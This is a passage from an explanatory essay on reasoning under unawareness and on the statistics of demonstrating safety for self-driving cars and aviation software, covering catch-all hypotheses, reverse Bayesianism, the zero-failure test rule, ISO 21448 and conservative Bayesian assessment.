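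The proof is short. Suppose someone is unaware of event E. By the third condition, they are unaware of being unaware of E. By the first, they don't know that they don't know that they are unaware of E. But by the second condition, "they don't know that they are unaware of E" is true in every state. So there is something true in every state that they don't know, which necessitation rules out. If K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows E, U(E) the set in which they are unaware of it, ¬ means "not" and Ω is the set of all states, the argument fits on a line:

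U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω)

Weaker assumptions don't help much. One alternative is monotonicity, the assumption that anyone who knows one event also knows whatever follows from it. This implies that a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Another is that people know trivial truths about the things they are aware of, such as "if it is raining, it is raining." This implies that a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

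People do overlook things, so the theorem points to a problem with the standard model. Dekel and colleagues trace it to two features of that model: every statement is either true or false in every state, and all that matters about a statement is the set of states in which it is true. The same states have to serve as both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own, although someone who has never thought of the burglar should have a less complete description. They sketch a model with separate, simpler states for the person, in which the overlooked statement is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a fuller model of this general kind for several people who may be unaware of different things.

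*On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues against abandoning the standard model. It says that an unaware person naturally violates necessitation, so economists shouldn't use that assumption to refute the model, and it proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had found a small example that satisfies their three conditions without necessitation or monotonicity, but they rejected it because the person in it is sometimes aware of something yet fails to know a trivial truth about it.

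In either case, a person's own list of states can't show what is missing from it.

### Adding "something else" to the list

One obvious remedy is to add a line for everything the list leaves out. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces the usual name for this line, the "catch-all", to a 1970 work by the philosopher Abner Shimony. In an exchange between statisticians reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), one speaker considers a "something else" hypothesis workable if the person using it can honestly regard it as improbable.

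The main difficulty is updating on new evidence. To apply Bayes' theorem, an investigator needs the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose a car has been braking for no apparent reason, and investigators consider a sensor fault, a map error and "something else". They then learn that it happens only at dusk. They can estimate how probable this pattern would be with a faulty sensor or a bad map, but "something else" covers every cause that nobody has thought of. Some of those causes would make the pattern almost certain and others would make it very unlikely. The investigators can't average these probabilities without knowing the causes, so the likelihood is undefined. The table shows what happens if they guess a value for it.

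| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood of dusk pattern | Probability after, if the guess is 0.01 | Probability after, if the guess is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Map error | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Something else | 0.2 | A guess | 0.03 | 0.71 |

The investigators should replace the sensor if their guess is low and keep looking if it is high. But in both columns, a sensor fault is 10/3 times as probable as a map error before rounding, because the catch-all drops out of that comparison. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, therefore recommended comparing the hypotheses that scientists actually have and not calculating a probability for the catch-all. Shimony similarly confined probabilities to the possibilities that a particular investigation considers. This advice is reasonable for choosing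 between two theories, but it is less useful for deciding whether the car is safe with a new sensor, because the better of two explanations may still be wrong.

De Canson thinks philosophers have exaggerated how hard it is to reason about possibilities we have not conceived. Someone given a wrapped book may have considered only that it is a novel or poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably neither, even without being able to say what it is. Hypotheses we have conceived can also be hard to assess. A person with no training in physics may have heard of two rival theories and have no better idea how probable they are than how probable it is that both are wrong.

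This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can ever give the catch-all a probability. It works less well for likelihoods. Knowing the giver's tastes helps the recipient judge whether the book is unusual, but not how heavy the parcel should be if it is.

Steele and Stefánsson have a different objection. "All other ways the world might be" may not be a clear idea, because a person would need to grasp the complete set of possibilities to know which ones their list leaves out. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the person suspects they have missed and may be able to fill in later. Most practical uses need only this version, but it doesn't work for people who don't suspect that anything is missing, and they are probably in the most danger.

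### What past surprises show

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have good reason to suspect that their lists of possible theories are incomplete. He studied nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including those of Charles Darwin and August Weismann. These scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as their own theories, and that later scientists accepted. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position when they choose a fundamental theory by eliminating its rivals, because they can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of.

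An older argument, the pessimistic induction, starts from the fact that many successful theories turned out to be false. Stanford's version is about the people who produce theories, so it extends more easily to other experts. An accident investigator who settles on a cause by ruling out the others can likewise miss one they have not thought of.

The argument can also be used against the claim that nothing is known about the catch-all. De Canson points out that physicists who know how many theories their predecessors abandoned have evidence that the right theory is one nobody has formulated. If specialists in some field had missed the correct explanation in seven of the last ten comparable cases, 0.7 would be a sensible starting probability for "something else" in the next one.

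It is hard to decide which cases are comparable. Modern biologists have better instruments than Darwin and many more colleagues to correct them, so they may miss less. The record also leaves out surprises that nobody has discovered, which makes the rate look too low. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total probability of the kinds of event missing from a sample, but only under assumptions about how the sample arose. Even a good estimate of how often surprises happen does not show what the next one will be or how much harm it will do.

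### Revising beliefs after a discovery

When someone does discover a new possibility, the old probabilities have to change to make room for it. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the ratios between them should stay the same. If A and B are two rival possibilities, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

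Reverse Bayesianism is named for reversing ordinary Bayesian learning. Ordinarily, when evidence rules out a possibility, the probabilities of the others rise in proportion until they add up to 1 again. Under reverse Bayesianism, when a new possibility joins the list, the probabilities of the others fall in proportion.

The car maker from earlier gave glare a probability of 0.6 and worn lane markings 0.4. An engineer now finds that condensation on the camera lens can also cause a dangerous failure. If condensation gets a probability of x, glare gets 0.6(1 − x) and worn markings get 0.4(1 − x).

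| Condensation | Glare | Worn markings | Glare ÷ markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

All three rows obey the rule, and it doesn't favour any of them. Reverse Bayesianism settles only how the old hazards compare with each other, so the car maker must get x from somewhere else, such as tests of the camera in damp weather. This is a serious limitation in practice, because people usually most want to know the size of the new hazard.

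Even that is doubtful, because a new possibility can change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair, not just friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. That would explain what made him suspicious, so he should now consider an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship than he did before.

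The same could happen to the car maker. Suppose it thought glare was a more likely cause than worn markings because most of the failures happened in the early morning. Lenses also mist up then, so condensation explains the same pattern, and glare should lose more of its probability than worn markings do.

Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the rule, under which the ratio between two old possibilities stays fixed only if the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. Two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) cause trouble for this version too. In the first, a guest in a shared flat hears singing in the shower. The guest knows that a landlord and his tenant, Bob, live there, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then the guest realises there may be another tenant. In the second, someone about to see a fair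 ten-pence coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, and so gives heads and the lion 0.5 each. Then they learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the natural results are as follows.

| Example | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord: 0.5 falls to 0.4 | Bob: 0.5 falls to 0.4 | Another tenant: 0.2 |
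| Coin | Heads: stays at 0.5 | Lion: 0.5 falls to 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 |

Reverse Bayesianism gives the right answer for the singer. For the coin, it would reduce the probabilities of heads and the lion to 0.4 each, so a fair coin would have a 0.6 chance of landing tails. The restricted version gives the same wrong answer because it treats the discovery as irrelevant to heads and the lion, which are both incompatible with Stonehenge. Both examples start with the same numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers can be right about both.

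Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to the flat would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of Bob's would be astonished, even if neither had ever thought of the possibility. Mahtani accepts that this explanation may not apply to radically new concepts. It probably does apply to many of the unknown knowns in engineering.

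Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that this takes two steps, revising the set of possibilities and then spreading belief over the new set, and that theorists need an account of the first before they can state a rule for the second. On that view, the onlooker would presumably begin by recognising that Stonehenge is a kind of tails. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) develop a more general theory in which a discovery can rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones.

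A simple rule is unlikely to cover every case. Pettigrew found that the main arguments for the standard way of responding to new evidence no longer lead to the same conclusion when applied to new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that rationality places no general constraint on how a person's probabilities should change after discovering a new possibility. For the car maker, this means re-examining the evidence for each hazard on the list, because adjusting the old figures by a formula may preserve a mistake.

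### Choosing with an incomplete list

People often have to act before they discover what they have missed. They can set aside a reserve, such as money, time or extra strength in a beam. In decision theory, the equivalent is to give the unforeseen a probability and a value and include it in the calculation. Karni and Vierø (2014) developed a theory of this kind, in which people assign a value even to consequences they can't imagine and that may not exist.

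Steele and Stefánsson apply the idea to solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Suppose the foreseen results of going ahead are worth 10 units on average, compared with zero for doing nothing. A policy-maker assigns a probability of 0.1 to an unforeseen result and expects it to be worth −120. The average value of going ahead is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, so doing nothing looks better, although going ahead would be better if every possible result had been foreseen.

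This approach needs at least a rough probability for the unforeseen and an estimate of how bad it would be. Both are likely to come from experience with earlier technologies. Steele and Stefánsson add a test of consistency. People who expect only to become aware of more possibilities, without losing information or judgment, should already hold the average of the opinions they expect to have later. If an inspector thinks that next year she will put the chance of an unlisted cause at either 0.1 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely, she should put it at 0.3 today. Otherwise, a bookmaker could sell her a series of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. The test can expose complacency, but it can't show whether her forecasts are accurate.

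Another approach is to prefer options that can be reversed. In the 1920s, Australians wanted to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. They could uproot it by hand, which they could stop at any time, or release a moth that eats it, which would be very hard to remove once it was breeding. They released the moth, and it eradicated the cactus, but Steele and Stefánsson note that other imported species turned out much worse.

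If two options look equally good, people can choose the reversible one without estimating the probability of an unforeseen problem. They only need to believe that such a problem is possible and that they might discover it in time to act. But reversible options usually cost more, and deciding how much extra to pay does require estimating that probability. Reversing a decision also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. And people may be wrong about which options are reversible, since they may not have thought of what would make one permanent.

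The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It uses no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate them. In a simplified version of the prickly pear decision, the worst result of releasing the moth is that the cactus thrives and the money is wasted. The worst result of carrying on as before is only that the cactus thrives, so maximin favours carrying on.

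However, maximin depends heavily on the list of outcomes. If nobody has thought that the moth might eat native plants, that outcome isn't on the list and can't affect the choice. Adding "something terrible that we haven't thought of" doesn't help, because it belongs under every option. All the options then have the same worst outcome, and maximin can't separate them. Maximin can do without probabilities only by assuming that people already know the worst that can happen.

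The precautionary principle has had more influence on public policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version needs no exact probability, but somebody must have identified a threat, so it suits Knight's uncertainty better than unawareness. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a new activity to show first that it is safe. These do cover unforeseen harms, but no one can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so a strict reading would rule out almost everything new.

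In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the more general objection that regulation and delay carry risks too, so a strong precautionary principle forbids the precaution along with the activity. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. A ban on a new medicine protects patients from side effects but harms those the medicine would have cured. Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle, which focuses on the worst case when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

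Delay can cause unforeseen harm as well as known harm. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative. Nobody making the decision was thinking about climate change, so a cautious official who preferred familiar coal to an unfamiliar dam would have chosen the option with the larger unforeseen harm. In the solar radiation management example, the policy-maker counted unforeseen harm from going ahead but none from doing nothing. If warming also has a 0.1 chance of causing an unforeseen harm worth −40, doing nothing has an average value of −4, and going ahead, at −3, becomes the better choice.

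Defenders of precaution can reply that new activities surprise people more often than familiar ones, because familiar ones have been tried for longer. This is often true, and it is a good reason to be more careful with a new technology than with an old one. But the reply compares two probabilities, so anyone who relies on it needs at least a rough idea of how often each kind of activity produces surprises, and how much a long record without surprises lowers the chance of one.

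## How long must a system run without failure before it counts as safe?

People reasonably trust a machine more when it has run for a long time without failing, and engineers have a formula for how long it has to run. The formula suits unforeseen hazards in one respect, because testers count every failure, whatever its cause, and don't have to list the causes beforehand. But if failures must be very rare, the test may take too long to be practical. The formula also works only if failures occur at a constant rate and future conditions resemble those of the test.

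### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system's failures occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate. The number of failures in a test then follows the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. If testers should expect λ failures on average, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The probability of no failures is therefore e^(−λ). A system that averages A failures per hour will average AT failures in T hours, so its probability of getting through a T-hour test without failing is e^(−AT).

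Let A be the highest rate that a regulator will accept, and α the greatest chance the regulator will take of passing a system that is worse than that. The test is long enough if e^(−AT) is no more than α, which gives the zero-failure rule:

T ≥ −ln(α) / A

Engineers call α the significance level and 1 − α the confidence level. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. To show at that confidence level that a system fails less than once per 1,000 hours on average, they must therefore run it for about 3,000 hours without a failure.

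American regulators want catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To show that a system meets the target under the zero-failure rule, engineers would need three billion failure-free flying hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

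Cars have an easier target. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation popularized this figure in 2016, and Strigini (2021) equates it to 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph for 12.5 years. A large robotaxi company can now cover that distance much faster, but only with cars regulators have already allowed on the road.

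"95% confidence" means that a system exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. Suppose regulators test 1,000 systems, of which 990 are at the limit and ten are almost perfect. About 50 of the 990 will pass by luck, along with the ten good ones, so most of the systems that pass will be no better than the limit.

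Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Allowing one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million. But testers can't plan for 275 million miles and then extend the test to 435 million if a death occurs, because that gives a bad car a second chance to pass. It would raise the probability of passing a car whose death rate is right at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

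### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers cases like the car that brakes for a road sign. Its stated scope excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and ordinary faults, which have their own standard. The standard's four areas might look like this for the motorway car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: light rain, which the car handles well in tests | Area 2: heavy rain, which shortens the range of the cameras |
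| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd-shaped trailer that nobody has considered and the car handles well | Area 3: a certain size of road sign that makes the car brake |

A developer can shrink area 2 by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. To shrink area 3, the developer first has to discover the scenarios in it, and each discovery moves a scenario into area 2. The scenarios in area 4 are harmless, but nobody can tell in advance whether an unknown scenario belongs there or in area 3.

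*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's separate clauses on known and unknown scenarios. Under the clause on unknown scenarios, the developer must show that the total residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) meets criteria set earlier in the process, but doesn't have to name those scenarios. The recommended methods include exploring real traffic and running a test fleet for a long time.

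An annex to the standard gives an example for automatic emergency braking. The hazardous behaviour is braking when there is nothing to brake for, because the car behind may hit the braking car. False braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The developer calculates this benchmark by dividing the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The developer can then apply a safety factor to make the target stricter, and uses the zero-failure rule to convert the target into a distance that the system must drive without failure.

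Suppose drivers in some country cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 5 million kilometres. With a safety factor of two, false braking must happen less than once in 10 million kilometres. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million kilometres of driving without one false braking event. The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses only 67%, which would reduce the distance to about 11 million kilometres. If the car brakes falsely after 29 million kilometres, it fails the test, and the engineers may have to modify it and start again from zero.

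This test works well for failures with unforeseen causes. If a road sign that nobody has thought about makes the car brake, testers count the event just as they would one with a familiar trigger. But the test can miss unforeseen harms, because testers record only the kinds of event they have decided to look for. If pedestrians get used to stepping out in front of cautious self-driving cars and then do the same with ordinary ones, a count of false braking won't include that harm.

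### Attempts to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce the required test distance. They found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. Continental funded the work and would presumably have welcomed a shortcut. The reviewers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but they give reasons for each.

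The simplest way to shorten the test is to accept less confidence. By the zero-failure rule, a test at 99% confidence takes about 4.2 times as much driving as one at 67%. But at 67%, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the acceptable limit has a one in three chance of passing. The reviewers warn that people may see an unjustified reduction in confidence as negligence.

A better method allows for the fact that most false braking hurts nobody. If only one event in 20 leads to a collision, the developer can allow 20 times as many events, and the required distance falls from 30 million kilometres to 1.5 million. The calculation is sound if the one-in-20 figure is right, but that figure has to come from earlier events, and an unforeseen trigger may cause braking in more dangerous places. A car that brakes for a motorway sign will do so in fast traffic, where a collision is more likely than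 on a quiet street.

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can provide more data. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics used to estimate rare extremes, such as the size of a once-a-century flood, from a shorter record. Åsljung and colleagues applied it to near collisions in ordinary driving. Their estimates of the crash rate were consistent with traffic statistics and required far less driving than the zero-failure rule, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a crash. The method also works only for failures that have near misses. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often fails because of a particular combination of events, not because some stress gradually becomes too great. A car that brakes for signs of one size may show no problem with slightly smaller ones.

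Developers can also replay recorded drives through new software instead of repeating a road test after every change. This stops working if they change the sensors, because the recordings show what the old sensors saw. Testers could also drive on difficult roads and then correct the results to account for ordinary roads being easier. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had worked out how to do this for road tests, and testers would have to know which roads are difficult for that particular car. Scenario testing, in which engineers choose or search for hard situations, finds faults faster than ordinary driving, but there is no agreed way to convert a number of scenarios into a number of miles.

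### Why testing alone can't reach a billion hours

Two 1993 papers set out the problem for software whose failure could kill people. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. The paper calculates how long testers would have to wait on average for the first failure.

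| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought developers of such expensive systems could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

Reliability growth modelling, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, can still require impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's probability of failing on an input was 0.98 after the first fix and below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent faults are found first, so each remaining one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third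 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other direction and ask what testers may expect after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

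After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours without one, a 50% chance for the next 1,000 and only a 10% chance for the next 9,000. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion. Other ways to represent having no opinion give somewhat different answers, but Littlewood and Strigini are right that choosing a different one cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

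Any further confidence must come from what engineers knew before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources too weak. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives only an 11/12 (92%) probability that it will succeed next time. Some systems run several programs written by separate teams and compare the results, but the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

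Under these arguments, the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much anyone can test it. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and testers could try an input every tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to reach the target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people often credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

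Faster computers also let engineers simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but add that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are right. This is a serious difficulty for unknown unknowns. A simulator can combine familiar events in ways nobody expected, but a billion simulated miles won't include a kind of event missing from both the simulator's design and its data.

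### How airliners got there anyway

Airliners have a good safety record, though nobody tested their software for a billion hours before approval. The aviation software standard sets no numerical target for software because the committees that wrote it found no method of estimating the probability of remaining errors that gave figures they could trust enough. The standard relies on good practice instead.

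In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators seemed to require a very low failure probability and then adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that a system met the requirement. In 2011, they reported that others were using their argument to defend the standard, saying that it rightly does not require the number if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that people who disagree about which practices are best still need to compare how often the resulting systems fail, and that this is a question about probabilities.

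They later helped to develop a more sympathetic account. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that good engineering practices mainly provide confidence that software has no serious faults at all. Let p be the probability of that, and f the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

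p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't change. If the evidence supports a p of 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing. The zero-failure rule can't give this result, because a system with any constant failure rate above zero will eventually fail.

Rushby and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers what values of p they would accept. The explanation is plausible for airliners but less useful for a network that interprets camera images, because engineers have no complete specification to check the network against. Developers could more easily argue that a simple guard around the network has a high p.

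### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who want to combine earlier evidence with a road test usually use Bayes' theorem. To do so, they need a prior, which states how probable they thought every possible failure rate was before the test. Few people could justify a prior in such detail, and if the test produces no failures, the details the engineers invent can largely determine the answer.

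Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of the assessor's prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, and the assessor claims no more than that.

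In this example, the worst prior has only two possible rates. With a probability of 0.9, the car is exactly 100 times as safe as human drivers, which is the least that the assessor's belief allows. With a probability of 0.1, it is just slightly worse than human drivers, because an unacceptable car of that kind is the hardest to expose by testing. If A is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it, then each mile without a death favours the safe car slightly. After n such miles, the odds on the safe car are

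odds after = odds before × e^((A − ε)n)

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs ln(19/9)/(A − ε) miles, or about 69 million. The table gives the distance for other starting beliefs.

| Belief before the test that the car is 100 times as safe | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
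| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row is trivial because the assessor has the required confidence before the car moves, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief might come from verifying simple safety systems that back up the trained networks. The belief must also account for unforeseen hazards, since those can kill people too, so checking a list of known hazards is not enough to justify 90% confidence.

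Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, shows how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose analysts claim that a system has a one in ten million chance of causing an accident on each mission, but there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, so refining the original estimate would barely change the result. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as real examples of such mistaken estimates.

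The conservative method is stricter than the classical one once people have died. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor with the 90% belief needs 79 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis. They think the extra caution is in the public interest.

An assessment meant to be conservative can still be too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that the worst prior depends on the claim. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a failure rate differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of completing the next thousand trips without failure, so an assessor who uses one in place of the other may be too optimistic. Poor records can cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data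 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

### Starting small

A regulator can approve a system for part of its lifetime at a time. Rushby and colleagues use the example of a new type of aircraft, which may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime. Airbus's A320 series had already made more than 62 million by 2014. Flight tests before approval may provide only about 1,000, far too few to support a prediction for the whole lifetime. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few of the aircraft will be in service. If those months pass without a failure,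 they provide evidence about the following six, when the fleet will be larger.

The formula for faultless software shows how this works. Suppose the regulator starts with a 90% belief that the software has no serious faults, and the aircraft have made r flights without a failure. The probability that the next m flights will also be free of failures is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − f)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − f)ʳ]

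Nobody knows f, so the regulator uses the value that gives the lowest result. Software with a very high f would probably have failed already, and software with a very low f would probably survive the next stage too, so that value lies between the two extremes.

| Size of the next stage | Lowest chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| As many flights as so far | 97.4% |
| 9 times as many | 92.9% |
| 99 times as many | 90.5% |

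After 1,000 test flights, the next 1,000 therefore have at least a 97.4% probability of being free of failures. If they are, the regulator can allow 2,000 more on the same terms. After 16 such stages, the total passes 65 million flights.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing any new type of system in this way. They aim to keep the risk of accidents acceptable at each stage while using safe operation as evidence for expanding further.

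This is probably the most useful of these methods against unknown unknowns, because part of its benefit doesn't depend on the probabilities. If a fault that nobody imagined appears while only 50 cars are on the road, it can hurt fewer people than it could with 50,000, even if the 90% belief was badly wrong. But some hazards appear only at scale, and a good record with a small fleet is little evidence about those. For example, if cars stop wherever they are when the mobile phone network fails, 50 stationary cars are a nuisance, but 50,000 could keep ambulances from getting through a city.

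### Moving to a new city or season

Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which gives the assessor 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers there. The company now wants to use the car in a second city, whose roads seem no more dangerous. How many more miles the car must drive without a death to reach the same confidence depends on how sure the assessor is that the second city's roads are no more dangerous.

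| Confidence that the car is no less safe in the second city | Further miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the comparison between the two cities requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence in the comparison, the company needs more miles than it did in the first city, even though it now has more evidence. This happens because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the car was very safe in the first city, but has no such belief about the second, only a belief about how the two compare.

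*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) includes a starting belief about both settings. In its example, a car that has driven through autumn and winter stays in the same city for spring and summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios such as rain and poor visibility make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

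With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. Confidence is levelling off by then, and its limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs and the target as well as the amount of winter driving. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, but using them is still worthwhile because the company already has the winter record and would have to pay for the summer tests.

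The levelling off makes sense, because no amount of winter driving can rule out a danger found only in summer. The 90% figure also depends on how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare the seasons, which is by counting conditions that people already consider adverse. If melting road tar confuses the car's cameras and nobody has thought of it, the comparison leaves it out. The example also assumes that the car stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates for future work.

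### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of future use, and most assume that each mile is independent of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the second assumption is wrong. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a series of mistakes, so failures come in clusters. A long run without failures may then mean only that the car has not yet met the conditions that cause them. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor allows for this and starts with too little confidence in the system, successful tests will eventually reduce that confidence further. In some cases, a record with no failures is less reassuring than one with a few, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

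The assumption of a constant failure rate is equally fragile. Suppose a self-driving car causes one death per billion miles on most roads, but one per million miles on roads with a new kind of reflective sign that nobody has linked to danger. During the test, 0.1% of the car's miles are on roads with these signs. Its average rate is then about two deaths per billion miles, less than a fifth of the human rate. The car has a 58% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and if it does, the regulator will be right to conclude that it is safer than human drivers on the mix of roads used in the test.

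The highways agency then puts the new signs on 10% of the roads. The car's software hasn't changed, but the car now causes about 101 deaths per billion miles, more than nine times the human rate. The test result was correct for the mix of roads at the time, but that mix has since changed.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by estimating a separate failure rate for each set of conditions, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for safety-related machine learning components. If they know how often the car fails in rain and how often it rains in another city, they can work out its average failure rate there. This takes more data, because each set of conditions needs its own record. In the example, somebody would also have had to record which miles had the new signs, and nobody had a reason to do that before the first crash.

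## Can the chance of meeting a never-seen situation be estimated?

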